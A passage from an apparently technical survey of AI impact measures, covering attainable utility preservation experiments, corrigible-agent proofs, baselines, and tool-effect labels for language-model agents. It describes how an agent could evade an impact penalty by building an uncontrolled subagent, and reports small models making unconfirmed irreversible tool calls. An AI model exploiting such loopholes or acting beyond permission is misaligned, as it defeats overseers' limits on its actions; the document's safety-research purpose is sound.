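| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
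| Relative reachability, inaction baseline, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Every version avoided the damage to the crate and the person. Their results differed only on the tests for bad incentives, so those results depend on the baseline and on whether gains count, not on using goals instead of states. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains.

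The version without a model failed the off-switch test because of the delayed effect described above. The version that passed every test used a perfect model of the environment to plan nine steps ahead, although it learned its auxiliary Q-values from experience.

More surprisingly, five random goals were enough to protect the crate. Turner and colleagues suggest that attainable utilities are correlated, so an action that damages one goal usually damages many. A simplified calculation suggests why so few goals are needed. Suppose a push puts half the states permanently out of reach. With γ close to 1, attainable utility depends mostly on the highest-reward state the agent can reach and stay in. For a random goal, that state is in the unreachable half with probability 1/2. A penalty based on one random goal would therefore miss the damage half the time, but a penalty based on five would miss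 it only one time in 32.

The same calculation shows that random goals can fail to cover a particular state. If an action puts only one state in a hundred out of reach, the probability that none of thirty random goals involves that state is 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74. The lost state might be the only one that anybody cares about. Random goals protect an agent's options in general, which helps people only to the extent that their own goals depend on many of the same options.

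When the agent reaches the goal cell, the episode ends and it can earn nothing more under any auxiliary goal. The penalty then equals the scale λ, so the penalised reward for finishing is exactly 1 − λ. In the experiments, the agent never finished its task in any environment when λ was above 1, whatever random goals it had. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a large λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. That worked in these grids, but Armstrong and Levinstein's warning about lowering the weight step by step still applies to more powerful AIs.

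Lower values of γ made the agent tend to stay still. With heavy discounting, the Q-values depend mainly on the agent's immediate surroundings, so a single step in any direction changes them. Values of γ very close to 1 also made the results worse, because the agent needed more experience to learn the Q-values.

### SafeLife

A table of Q-values is impossible in an environment with billions of states. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), replaced the tables with neural networks and tested AUP in SafeLife, a set of environments based on Conway's Game of Life. In that game, each cell of a grid is alive or dead, and its next condition depends on how many of its neighbours are alive. SafeLife adds an agent that can walk, create or destroy neighbouring cells, or do nothing.

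The agent earned reward for building grey patterns in marked places or for removing red cells. Some levels also contained green patterns that didn't affect its reward and that it could easily destroy on the way. The researchers scored side effects against the inaction baseline, comparing where the green cells were at the end of an episode with where they would have been without the agent. Disturbing one pattern typically added about 4 to the score. The penalty during training used the stepwise baseline instead.

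The auxiliary goal came from the agent's own observations. For 100,000 steps, the agent acted at random and recorded what it saw. The researchers then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each observation and tries to reconstruct it from the compressed version. They compressed each observation to a single number, without choosing what it should represent, and used it as the only auxiliary reward. A second network was trained for a million steps to learn the Q-values for this reward, and the agent then trained on the penalised reward for another 3.9 million. The formula averaged over the auxiliary goals and had no scale term, so its values of λ, which rose to 0.1, aren't comparable with those in the gridworlds.

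The comparison agent trained with the same algorithm, PPO, but without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Reward compared with the unpenalised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while other cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

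The researchers also tested a penalty on the difference between the present state and the starting state. In the three tasks where little changes without the agent, this penalty did well on side effects, beating AUP in two, but the agent earned less reward. In the last task, new yellow cells keep appearing whatever the agent does. There, the agent with this penalty wandered erratically and usually earned nothing, whereas AUP more than halved the side effects. The starting state had already proved a poor baseline in changing gridworlds, and the same problem appeared in this much larger environment.

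AUP agents sometimes earned more reward than agents without a penalty, which is harder to explain. A penalty can't raise the maximum task reward an agent can earn, but it can help the agent learn. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have guided the agent towards useful behaviour during training. If so, some of the fall in side effects could come from better learning rather than from preserving the agent's ability to achieve other goals.

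The choice of auxiliary reward also mattered. When the researchers replaced the autoencoder with a random combination of the pixels, the penalty roughly halved the side effects in the last task but achieved little in most of the others. So describing the reward as randomly generated needs some qualification, since the version that worked best used some structure learned from the environment.

A further set of experiments on the easiest building task varied the settings:

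| Setting | Side-effect score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.25 | 31.4 |
| One auxiliary goal, λ up to 0.1 (default) | 2.19 | 30.9 |
| One auxiliary goal, λ up to 0.5 | 0.99 | 12.1 |
| One auxiliary goal, λ up to 1 | 0.34 | 3.2 |
| One auxiliary goal, λ up to 5 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| Two auxiliary goals, λ up to 0.1 | 2.42 | 29.6 |
| Four auxiliary goals, λ up to 0.1 | 3.77 | 9.6 |
| Eight auxiliary goals, λ up to 0.1 | 1.27 | 0.2 |

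Raising λ reduced side effects mainly by stopping the agent from working. Adding goals didn't help either, although it had in the gridworlds. With four goals, the agent earned less than a third of the reward it earned with one, and it caused more side effects. The researchers had no explanation for this result, which counts against the idea that adding goals automatically makes the penalty more reliable.

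In these experiments, the default agent caused about 52% of the unpenalised agent's side effects, compared with 28% in the main comparison on the same task. The two sets of experiments used different randomly generated levels, so the size of the benefit may vary considerably between levels. Turner and colleagues also tested the agents on the same levels used for training. When they instead gave the agent a new level in every episode, the best setting reduced the side-effect score from 5.04 to 3.95 with almost no loss of reward, a smaller but still useful improvement.

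The published NeurIPS reviews of *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) are mostly favourable but raise some practical concerns. One reviewer pointed out that realistic settings may have no obvious no-op and that a long period of random exploration may be impractical. For example, a robot can't spend its first 100,000 steps acting randomly in a real kitchen to find out what it should avoid breaking. Another reviewer asked what a given reduction in the side-effect score would mean in a more realistic environment. A third regarded the work as a proof of concept, not a thorough comparison with other methods.

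In SafeLife, no cell is born or dies in the eight squares around the agent, so an agent that stands beside a changing pattern disturbs it even if it does nothing. The penalty for standing there is zero, because the agent's action is the no-op and the baseline compares it with the same no-op.

### Reward and what the agent pursues

Both Turner experiments are now mainly of historical interest because they used small agents that learned a single task from scratch, and the later one is from 2020. Such results are often interpreted as if the trained agent's goal were reward. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argued that this need not be so. During training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and the agent may end up with a different goal.

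The warning applies differently to the two experiments. The gridworld planners calculated the penalised reward of each possible course of action and chose the best, so they optimised it directly. The SafeLife agents didn't calculate the penalty when choosing an action. Training with the penalty made them more likely to walk around green patterns, but this doesn't show whether they would preserve the ability to achieve other goals in an unfamiliar place. Even if a designer specifies the right penalty, the agent can learn a habit that merely coincided with a low penalty in training.

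### A version for agents that cannot see the whole state

More recent work has adapted the penalty for agents with incomplete information. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses AUP as one part of a design for corrigible agents, which let people correct them or shut them down. In the basic setting, an assistant can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to approve it. Neither the assistant nor the person sees the full state of the world.

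The assistant maximises a weighted sum of five terms, in decreasing order of weight: deferring to the person, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing its task. The impact penalty is

(1/k) Σᵢ |E_b[uᵢ] − E_b′[uᵢ]|

where b gives the probability of each state according to the assistant's beliefs before it acts, and b′ gives the probabilities afterwards. Each of the k auxiliary functions uᵢ gives a state a value between 0 and 1. For example, one of them might be 1 if the off switch works and 0 if it doesn't.

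This differs from the original AUP in two relevant ways. It uses the value of the state itself, not the most the agent could get from it. Nayebi also defines the no-op as leaving the world exactly as it is, so the baseline is the assistant's belief about the present state. In the restaurant with the conveyor belt, a person who eats the sushi during the step would therefore change the auxiliary values and add to the penalty, even though the assistant didn't cause this.

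Beliefs can also change without the world changing. Suppose the assistant thinks a vase is intact with probability 0.5, and the person's reply reveals that it is already broken. The expected value of "the vase is intact" falls from 0.5 to 0, so the assistant incurs a penalty for learning something.

Nayebi proves that an assistant with the right weights always waits for approval, leaves the switch alone and tells the truth, and that it chooses the message with the least impact. The proof that it waits relies on the first term, which gives the assistant 1 for waiting and −1 for doing anything else. With a large enough weight, this term outweighs anything the assistant could gain elsewhere. The impact penalty separately rules out truthful messages that lead to avoidable changes.

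The penalty weight λ must be large enough that the smallest possible nonzero impact outweighs the full range of the task reward. In the office robot example, the detour's penalty was 0.05 and the task reward ran from 0 to 1, so λ would have to be above 20. But that robot stops working when λ reaches 18. AUP is attractive because it lets the agent accept a small impact to get its job done, and that compromise is therefore not available here.

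Nayebi also proves that if the assistant has learned its five terms imperfectly and plans imperfectly, the probability of a violation in a single round is at most a constant times the total error. The constant is smaller when the weights are further apart.

The guarantee is much weaker over many rounds. The limit on the probability of failure contains the factor

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹

for T rounds, which grows very quickly if γ is small. But the proof also requires the weights to outweigh everything that might happen later, and choosing larger weights achieves this only if γ is below 1/3 at most. With γ = 0.3 and ten rounds, the factor is about 73,000, so the errors would have to be tiny for the limit to mean anything. For larger values of γ, Nayebi relies on clipping the rewards to a narrow range.

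A further result, on whether people benefit over many rounds, requires the lowest expected task utility in any safe history to be at least as high as the upper limit on task utility. The two can at best be equal, and the formula then allows no error. The result for a single round doesn't have this problem, but it assumes that people shut the assistant down whenever they should expect its action to be worse than stopping.

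These theorems are about idealised assistants. For language models, Nayebi suggests estimating the impact penalty from distances between the model's internal representations, but the theorems don't show that such distances would estimate it correctly. Nayebi lists extending the method to agents that work for hours, rather than chats of about 4,000 tokens, as future research.

### An agent that penalises only losses

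Another method derived from AUP gives the agent a reason to help people as well as to avoid damage. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, based their experiments on a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent in their gridworld has to reach a goal. Vats may stand in its way, and some of them may contain a trapped person.

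As in the original AUP, the agent learns Q-values for random auxiliary rewards and compares each action with a no-op. But its penalty counts only losses:

(1/N) Σᵢ |min(0, Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅))|.

The agent also receives a bonus for actions that raise the same Q-values calculated from the other person's position. It can get trapped in a vat itself, so it learns from experience that being in one makes every goal unattainable. Using these Q-values for the other person assumes that being trapped is equally bad for them, which seems reasonable here even if their goals are different.

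Tong and colleagues tested the agent with and without each part. In the simplest environments, with a vat on the shortest path, the results were:

| Reward | Vats left intact, nobody trapped | Vats left intact, person trapped | People rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| Task and penalty | 99.5% | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| Task and bonus | 1% | 0% | 100% |
| All three | 99% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

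The unpenalised agent rescued the person only because smashing the vat was the quickest way to its goal. With the penalty alone, the agent walked around the vat and left the person inside, as one would expect, since an impact penalty gives no credit for making anyone else better off. Adding the bonus solved the problem in this environment.

The results were less clear with more vats. In a layout with several vats and nobody trapped, the full method left 67% of the vats intact on average, compared with 50% for the agent without a penalty. The researchers compared their method with two other learning agents but not with the original AUP, so the experiments don't show whether counting only losses was an improvement. The experiments also didn't include an off switch, a case where a penalty on losses alone had failed in earlier tests.

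The agent also learns its Q-values by an unusual rule. Ordinary Q-learning moves each estimate up or down towards the latest result, but Tong and colleagues let the estimate only rise:

Qᵢ(s, a) ← max(Qᵢ(s, a), Rᵢ(s, a) + γ maxₐ′ Qᵢ(s′, a′)).

In a deterministic world, this finds the best result the agent can achieve. If chance is involved, it keeps only the luckiest outcome. Suppose a risky shortcut breaks a vat nine times out of ten. After one safe trip, the agent's estimate for the shortcut stays as high as if the vat never broke, and the penalty for taking it disappears.

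### Tools that declare their effects

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, a recent paper on language-model agents, keeps the form of the AUP penalty but replaces the Q-values with scores from a group of overseers, such as smaller models. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, instead tell the agent what its actions change. They study small language models that manage a simulated office by calling software tools. They don't use AUP, but they cite relative reachability as an earlier approach to the same concern.

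Every tool in their environment carries a label. A tool may compute something without using the state of the office, read that state, change it in a way that someone can correct later, or do something irreversible. Deleting an event and sending an email both count as irreversible, since the recipient can't unread the email. Each tool also lists which records it reads and writes. A program then replays the agent's calls and checks three rules:

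- The agent must get the user's confirmation before any irreversible action.
- It must not repeat an action that would have a further effect the second time, such as sending an email.
- It must read a record before changing it.

The program also fails any run in which a record unrelated to the task has changed. In effect, its baseline is the starting state, which causes no trouble here because only the agent's calls change the office.

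Declaring the effects of each tool is a return to listing the effects that matter, but the designer writes one list per tool instead of one per task. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) tries to avoid the list by learning which actions affect other goals. A declared effect is available before the agent first uses the tool, which is a considerable advantage when the tool deletes things.

The open question is whether agents learn to follow the rules or only memorise which tools need care. Before training, the main model, with 4 billion parameters, made 94 irreversible calls without confirmation in 498 office tasks. Training on correct examples eliminated these calls and raised the success rate from 53% to 99%. Kovalenko and Redchych then gave the models 547 online shop tasks with unfamiliar tools. The untrained model made 7 unconfirmed purchases, cancellations or refunds. One trained version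 made 37 and another made 24, although both completed more tasks than the untrained model.

The models had thus become more careful with familiar tools and less careful with new ones. During training, they had seen each tool's name and description but not its label, and they seem to have learned to associate asking with particular names. Kovalenko and Redchych therefore trained another version after adding the labels to the descriptions and renaming many of the tools. It made 19 unconfirmed calls in the shop, compared with 24 for the same training without labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. A version trained to decline requests that its tools couldn't serve made 64. Three other small models showed the same pattern, going from 1, 2 and 2 unconfirmed calls before training to 45, 6 and 39 afterwards.

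## When doing nothing is a poor point of comparison

Attainable utility preservation, like most recent penalties, compares an agent's action with a no-op. This comparison is informative only if the action's effects appear in time to be counted and the no-op leaves the world in a reasonable state. Neither condition always holds, and researchers have proposed several ways to repair or replace the comparison.

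### Effects that come later

Suppose an agent takes a vase from a shelf and puts it on a conveyor belt, where it will fall off the end and break two steps later. The stepwise baseline first compares a vase on the belt with a vase on the shelf, and both are intact. By the time the vase breaks, the baseline branches off from a state where the vase is already on the belt, so it breaks in the baseline too, and the agent is not penalized for the damage.

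Krakovna and colleagues correct this by comparing inaction rollouts from the two states. Let V(s) be the value of a state from one source, such as how easily the agent can reach some other state, or how much it could earn under one auxiliary reward. The rollout value is

RV(s₀) = (1 − γ) · [V(s₀) + γV(s₁) + γ²V(s₂) + …]

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow s₀ if the agent takes only no-ops. The weights add up to 1, so RV is an average over the whole future in which the near future counts for more. The penalty then uses RV wherever it used V before. In a deterministic environment, we can calculate it one state at a time:

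RV(s₀) = (1 − γ)V(s₀) + γRV(s₁).

(The paper prints an extra factor of 1 − γ on the last term, which doesn't match its own definition.)

Let V be 1 while the vase is intact and 0 once it has broken, and let γ = 0.99. The third row shows what happens if the agent changes its plan at the second step.

| Step and action | RV, actual state | RV, baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: puts the vase on the belt | 0.02 | 1 | 0.98 |
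| 2: does nothing | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 2, alternative: takes the vase off again | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

With rollouts, the agent receives almost the full penalty for a broken vase as soon as it puts the vase on the belt, although the difference at this first step would otherwise be 0.

An effect k steps away has weight γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, a vase that breaks after 100 steps adds 0.37 to the deviation, and one that breaks after 500 steps adds less than 0.01. Turner and colleagues instead compare the two rollouts at a single future step, which is simpler but misses anything that happens after that step.

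Lindner and colleagues object that an inaction rollout also predicts harm that the agent would have prevented. In the rollout, an agent that jumps over a gap does nothing after the jump, so it can't prepare to land. They suggest predicting an action's effects with another policy, such as the one the agent is following. This would help with the jump, but the prediction would then include the rest of the agent's task. If the baseline rollout still used inaction, the agent could be penalized for the results of its task at every step until it had finished.

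### Undoing harm and undoing the task

The third row of the table shows a further problem. Once an agent has put the vase on the belt, the penalty gives it no reason to save the vase. The agent has already incurred a penalty of 0.98. If gains count as well as losses, saving the vase adds another 0.99. If only losses count, saving the vase adds no penalty, but it doesn't reduce the earlier one.

The same problem arises with a car at a red light. Suppose the agent has to drive along a straight road, and the car keeps its speed unless the agent brakes. A pedestrian is crossing further along. When the agent accelerates, the rollout ends in a collision, and the agent is penalised for it whether or not it later brakes. Once the car is moving, doing nothing leads to the collision, so the agent gets no further penalty for driving on and may even be penalised for braking.

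The inaction baseline handles this case well. If the agent had done nothing since the start, the car would still be parked and the pedestrian unharmed, so the agent has a reason to brake. But the same baseline also gave an agent a reason to put a rescued vase back on the belt. A baseline that keeps penalizing a delayed effect until the agent reverses it will also keep penalizing the results of the task. This usefully gives the agent a reason to close a door it left open, but it also gives the agent a reason to undo its work once the task is finished.

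Krakovna and colleagues would accept this and rely on the task reward to protect the results of the task, but Lindner and colleagues reject that repair for the reasons given earlier. Another proposal is to restart the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a task reward. When the agent takes the vase off the belt and is rewarded, the baseline becomes what would happen if it did nothing from then on. The vase stays safe in that baseline, so the agent isn't penalized for keeping it safe. An agent on its way to the shop has not yet been rewarded, so its baseline is still the house with the door shut, and it has a reason to close the door.

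This works only if the reward marks completion of the task. If the designer also gives small rewards for progress, each one restarts the baseline, and the agent may earn one just after opening the door. The method also still needs rollouts when the baseline restarts, because some effects may be pending then, such as a vase that will fall after the agent reaches the shop.

Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph of the environment to sort effects by their causes. The direct effects of the goal state are consequences of the task, so the agent should leave them alone, but it may reverse anything else. The vase is intact because it is off the belt, which is the goal, so the agent should leave it intact. Opening the door is a step towards the shop and not an effect of having arrived there, so the agent may close it. They leave open how to extend this to tasks without a distinct goal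 state.

The rule also discourages a robot from undoing harmful consequences of achieving its goal. If the robot fills a bath and water seeps through the floor, the damp ceiling below is an effect of the full bath, so the rule would discourage the robot from drying it.

The inaction baseline also causes a practical problem because it makes the penalty non-Markovian. The same state can receive different penalties at step 10 and step 1,000, since the baseline has changed in between. One remedy is to compare the present state with one picked at random from the baseline trajectory. Another is to calculate a single penalty at the start by running the agent's policy and the inaction policy for the same random number of steps. This second remedy requires a model of everything the agent might do, whereas an inaction rollout requires only a model of the no-op.

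### The driver who lets go of the wheel

In all these examples except the moving car, a no-op is harmless. Krakovna and colleagues point out that when an agent is driving along a winding road, a no-op at any moment leads to a crash. The crash would spill the coffee in the car, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling it.

If gains count toward the penalty, the agent also incurs a penalty for steering. Suppose its attainable utilities add up to 20 if it follows the bend and 0.5 if it lets the car leave the road. With the original AUP scale, which divides by the total after a no-op, the penalty for steering is 19.5/0.5 = 39 before multiplying by λ. In the office example, the penalty for breaking the vase was 0.30. The agent incurs the steering penalty at every bend, and a high enough λ could make it prefer the crash.

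Starting the inaction baseline earlier doesn't always help. Lindner and colleagues note that if the agent takes over from a human driver on a highway, the car is already moving in the starting state. They consider how to choose a safe baseline for continuous control an open problem that designers must solve before using impact penalties there.

The obvious fix is a baseline that keeps the car on the road. Krakovna and colleagues mention this in their first paper, but warn that such a policy is hard to define without reference to the task. "Follow the road" doesn't specify which way to go at a junction, and a baseline that drives to the agent's own destination would already do the task. One could also train a simple, unambitious driver and penalise the more capable agent for departing from its behaviour. But the capable agent would then not be penalised for repeating the simple driver's mistakes.

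Researchers disagree about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues say it should represent a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues, in the 2020 paper, say it represents what happens by default, which may be bad, and is meant to filter out events the agent did not cause. The second view suits the sushi restaurant example, where the person would have eaten the sushi anyway. It suits the car example less well, because the crash happens "by default" only if the agent stops doing a job it has already taken on.

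Another option is to compare both the action and the no-op with the present state. The agent would then brake at the red light, because braking changes little and hitting the pedestrian changes a great deal. But an agent that lets someone switch it off loses nearly all the attainable utility it has now, so it would incur a large penalty for accepting shutdown. Using the present state as the baseline also brings back the incentive to interfere with other people's activities.

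### Comparing with what people expected

Another proposal uses what people expected the agent to do as the baseline. If someone steps on your foot, this gives the same result as a no-op baseline, since you expected the person to do nothing to your foot. But the two baselines give different results for driving. Compared with a no-op, every other driver affects you enormously just by staying awake, because if they all became unconscious there would be crashes and a huge traffic jam. Compared with what you expected, their normal driving has almost no impact on you, but a driver who lost consciousness and caused an accident would have a large one.

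A defender of inaction could start the baseline earlier, so that the other drivers never leave their garages. The roads would always be empty in that baseline, so every driver would have an impact on you by preventing you from driving at 120 miles per hour, which also seems wrong. It is also unclear when a person's inaction should begin, since people have no definite starting point like the start of an artificial agent's training episode.

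The more serious objection is that the expectation baseline is also a counterfactual. We have to work out how the world would have gone if the expected thing had happened, and we need information from people that may be hard to get. People may not have a single expectation. For example, someone surprised by a friend's behaviour may also think it was predictable from what the friend had done before.

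The proposal's supporter accepts these points and offers it as an account of what people would call impact, not as a penalty ready to be programmed. It captures that meaning better than a baseline of inaction does. But it has a further weakness as a penalty, because an agent that people expected to break things could break them without being penalized.

Its dependence on people may not be a decisive drawback. Victoria Krakovna said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that it is probably impossible to construct an impact measure that is both useful and independent of human values. If so, designers need some information from people anyway, and must choose whether to put it in the baseline or in the deviation measure.

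### Agents that build helpers

A no-op is also a poor reference if the agent has arranged for something else to act in its place, such as a subagent (a second machine that the agent builds to pursue its task). *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, a post by Armstrong, points out that with the stepwise baseline, the penalty in a deterministic world is zero whenever the agent takes a no-op. Once the subagent is running, the agent can therefore do nothing forever and incur no penalty, whatever the subagent does.

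Building the subagent might still bring a penalty, but the agent can avoid it, as an example on a small grid shows. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to reach a red button eight moves away, so the agent's attainable utility is γ⁸. The agent builds a robot next to itself and programs it to wait for two turns. If the agent then heads for the red button, the robot helps or hinders the agent just enough to keep the attainable utility at its old value. Otherwise, the robot is free to do the main task by any means.

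The trick works because attainable utility is itself a counterfactual. It is calculated as if the agent were pursuing the auxiliary goal, and the robot behaves well in that case. The agent never actually pursues the goal, so the restriction never applies.

Inaction rollouts remove part of this loophole. When the agent switches the robot on, the penalty is now based on what happens if the agent does nothing afterwards. The agent really does do nothing afterwards, so the robot can't behave one way in the prediction and another in reality. The comparison then works roughly like an inaction baseline that starts when the robot does. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* notes that the inaction baseline doesn't collapse to zero as the stepwise one does, because its definition doesn't depend on the agent's later actions.

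However, a subagent can weaken a penalty on gains even with the inaction baseline. In another layout, the agent starts eight moves from the red button and is rewarded for reaching a blue one. The short route to the blue button takes 9 moves but passes next to the red one, where the agent's attainable utility would rise from γ⁸ to γ. A winding route that never comes closer to the red button takes 28. With γ = 0.99, an agent that avoids the penalty by taking the long route earns 0.99²⁸, or about 0.75. If it instead spends 5 turns building a robot and sends the robot along the short route, it earns 0.99¹⁴, or about 0.87. The robot passes beside the red button, but the agent is still eight moves away, so its attainable utility doesn't change.

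This works only if the agent can't give the robot orders. If the agent could tell the robot to step onto the red button, it could reach the auxiliary goal in one turn, and its attainable utility would rise. A penalty meant to keep the agent from gaining power therefore gives it a reason to build a machine it doesn't control. The robot still has to stay off the red button, because the agent's attainable utility would also rise if it could collect the auxiliary reward by waiting. The penalty ends up restricting only what is done, which is a weaker constraint than limiting what the agent has the power to do.

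Penalties on losses work better. Suppose the agent starts 15 moves from the red button and has to give its own legs to the robot. Its attainable utility would fall from γ¹⁵ to 0, so it would be penalized for crippling itself unless the robot obeyed its orders. Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty on a long list of features is also unaffected, because a change to a feature counts the same whoever makes it.

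One reply to Armstrong is that, with suitable auxiliary rewards, building a subagent would incur a large penalty. Suppose one auxiliary function gives a reward in every state except the one just before the agent builds the robot. In a world where nothing else moves, that state continues if the agent does nothing, but a working robot soon changes it, so the two rollouts differ. Armstrong answered in the comments that this requires a general way to identify a subagent, which he suspects is impossible. He added that the penalty must also exceed what the agent would have incurred without the subagent, and that the subagent has very fine control over the auxiliary rewards.

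The reply to the first point is that nobody has to recognise a subagent, only the state that existed before it. This seems right, but it doesn't answer the second point. A single penalty for building the robot may be smaller than the total penalty the agent would otherwise build up step by step. On the winding road, for example, an agent with the stepwise baseline incurs a penalty for every turn of the wheel, and it could avoid those penalties by building a robot to drive.

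A subagent's attainable utility is not always well defined, so adding it to the agent's own does not always work. Instead of using a robot, for example, the agent could set a boulder rolling towards the blue button. There is no sensible answer to what the boulder could achieve if it pursued the red button, and a robot with a fixed program is not clearly different.

All these cases come from grids built by hand to show the loophole, not from agents that discovered it in training. To exploit the loophole, the agent needs a precise model of its own penalty, and a long list of auxiliary goals would make the robot's program harder to write. The cases still show that the AUP formula doesn't rule the behaviour out, which matters most for the highly capable agents that the penalty on power was meant to restrain.

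### Future tasks that would have been possible anyway

The 2020 method of Krakovna and colleagues, which rewards an agent for the future tasks it could still complete, starts from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. The extra reward is

r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · E[γ^Nᵢ(s)].

Here F(i) is the probability of future task i, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps it would take to complete that task from state s. D(s) is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ otherwise. In the experiments, every goal state was equally likely.

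A world with two states shows why a reward for being able to do future tasks needs a baseline. In the first state, a dish of sushi is on the belt. If the agent does nothing, a person eats the sushi and the world stays in the second state, but the agent can hold the dish back indefinitely. Suppose future tasks are equally likely to require either state. If we leave out the constant β(1 − γ), an agent that holds the dish back receives a reward of 0.5 + 0.5γ at each step, or 0.995 with γ = 0.99, because it can do the first task at once and the second after one step. An agent that lets the person eat receives only 0.5. The agent therefore has an incentive to interfere unless the second task is at least 100 times as likely as the first.

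The baseline removes this incentive, because the agent gets no extra credit for reaching a goal sooner than a reference agent that has followed the baseline policy since the start. Once the person has eaten the sushi in the baseline, the reference agent can never reach the first state, so the agent earns nothing for that task. Holding the dish back then earns 0.5γ, or 0.495, which is less than the 0.5 it still earns by letting the person eat.

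The same reasoning applies to every deterministic environment. The credit for a task never exceeds what the reference agent would earn, so no policy can earn more of the extra reward than the baseline policy does.

The researchers also chose β without using the hidden performance function. They took the highest value that still let the agent complete its task, or earn at least 90% of the full reward when it used the network. A designer could choose β this way outside a test environment, at least where trial runs are safe.

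The method still needs a good default. The paper assumes that the designer supplies the baseline policy, and it leaves the choice of one to later work. If the policy is to do nothing on the winding road, the reference agent crashes and can't complete any task that needs the car or its contents. The filter then removes those tasks, so the real agent again loses nothing by spilling the coffee. The method also doesn't discourage gains in power, because the agent is neither rewarded nor penalized for being able to reach a goal sooner than the reference agent.

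### Averaging over ways of doing the task

The remaining proposal compares the agent's behaviour with other ways of doing the same task. Suppose an agent has to fill a cauldron with water and floods the workshop while doing so. Compared with doing nothing, the full cauldron and the flood are both deviations. But every successful attempt ends with a full cauldron, and most don't cause a flood. The proposal averages over many ways of filling the cauldron and counts only the changes that the task did not require. If one way in ten causes a flood, a flood might count for 0.9 of its size and the full cauldron for nothing.

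This deals with several of the earlier cases. Most ways of driving to a destination keep the car on the road and the coffee in its cup, so steering is normal and a spill is a deviation. Most ways of going to the shop leave the front door shut, so leaving it open is also a deviation. The vase is intact after any successful rescue, so the agent has no reason to break it, provided that the list doesn't include taking the vase off the belt and putting it back.

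But computing the average also requires counterfactuals, because we have to work out what would have happened if the agent had used each way of filling the cauldron. "If the agent had used a hose" is less definite than "if the agent had taken a no-op", because it leaves open which hose, how fast the water ran and who was standing nearby. The average also depends on how the designer counts the alternatives. If the list has one entry for buckets and fifty for different hoses left running, a flood becomes the normal result.

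The list of alternatives is hardest to write for the tasks where low impact would matter most. In a well-known test problem, an AI must put two strawberries that are identical down to their cells on a plate, and do nothing else. Nobody knows how to make such strawberries, so the designers would have to rely on the AI for the alternatives to compare with its own plan.

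## What the comparison holds fixed: chance and other people

After choosing the action that replaces the agent's own in the baseline, a designer still has to decide what else in the baseline may differ from what actually happened. Chance events and other people's actions cause most of the difficulty.

### A coin the agent cannot affect

Suppose someone in the office tosses a fair coin while the robot stands idle. The deviation is 1 if the coin lands differently in the baseline and 0 otherwise. There are three ways to make the comparison:

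- With a fresh draw, the baseline contains a new toss. The two results differ half the time, so the robot has an expected penalty of 0.5 for doing nothing.
- With the same draw, the coin lands in the baseline as it actually did, so the penalty is always 0.
- If the measure compares probabilities or expected values, heads has a probability of 0.5 in both cases, and the penalty is again 0.

A constant penalty of 0.5 is harmless, but a fresh draw causes trouble when the robot can influence the event. Suppose a colleague eats the last sandwich in the fridge on 90% of days, apparently at random. If the robot leaves her alone, its expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If it pesters her until she eats the sandwich, the penalty falls to 0.10. The robot therefore has a reason to interfere even under the inaction baseline. That baseline removed the reason in the sushi restaurant, where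 nothing was random.

Comparing probabilities removes this incentive but misses some changes. If the robot turns the fair coin over after it lands and before anyone looks, the probability of heads is still 0.5, though the change matters to anyone who has bet on the toss. Detecting the change requires comparing outcomes under the same random draw.

| What the robot does | Fresh draw | Same draw | Probabilities |
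|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the fair coin alone | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Turns the coin over | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Leaves the colleague alone | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes sure she eats the sandwich | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A designer needs only the transition function to compare probabilities, and only a simulator, run twice, to compare outcomes using a fresh draw of the noise. Comparing outcomes under the same draw requires a structural causal model and usually an inference about what the noise was.

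### How impact measures treat chance

Armstrong and Levinstein compare probabilities with the AI on and off, while attainable utility preservation compares expected values. Naiff and Goel point out that its baseline isn't random even in a random environment, because each Q-value is an average over possible outcomes. But if an agent secretly swapped two people's lottery tickets before the draw, both would have the same chance of winning as before, so the Q-values for auxiliary goals based on who wins wouldn't change.

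Relative reachability compares two particular states. In a random environment the baseline state is random, so the penalty depends on how the designer draws it. The designer can run the simulator separately for the baseline, which gives a fresh draw, or reuse the random numbers from the actual run, which gives the same draw.

The method based on future tasks has a similar ambiguity, because its credit depends on the larger of two waiting times. Suppose a goal is equally likely to take 1 or 3 steps to reach, and γ = 0.9. An agent that has only followed the baseline policy earns an expected credit of 0.81 if it has the same luck as the reference agent. If their luck is independent, it earns 0.77, so it loses credit even though it has changed nothing.

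### Two treatments with the same success rate

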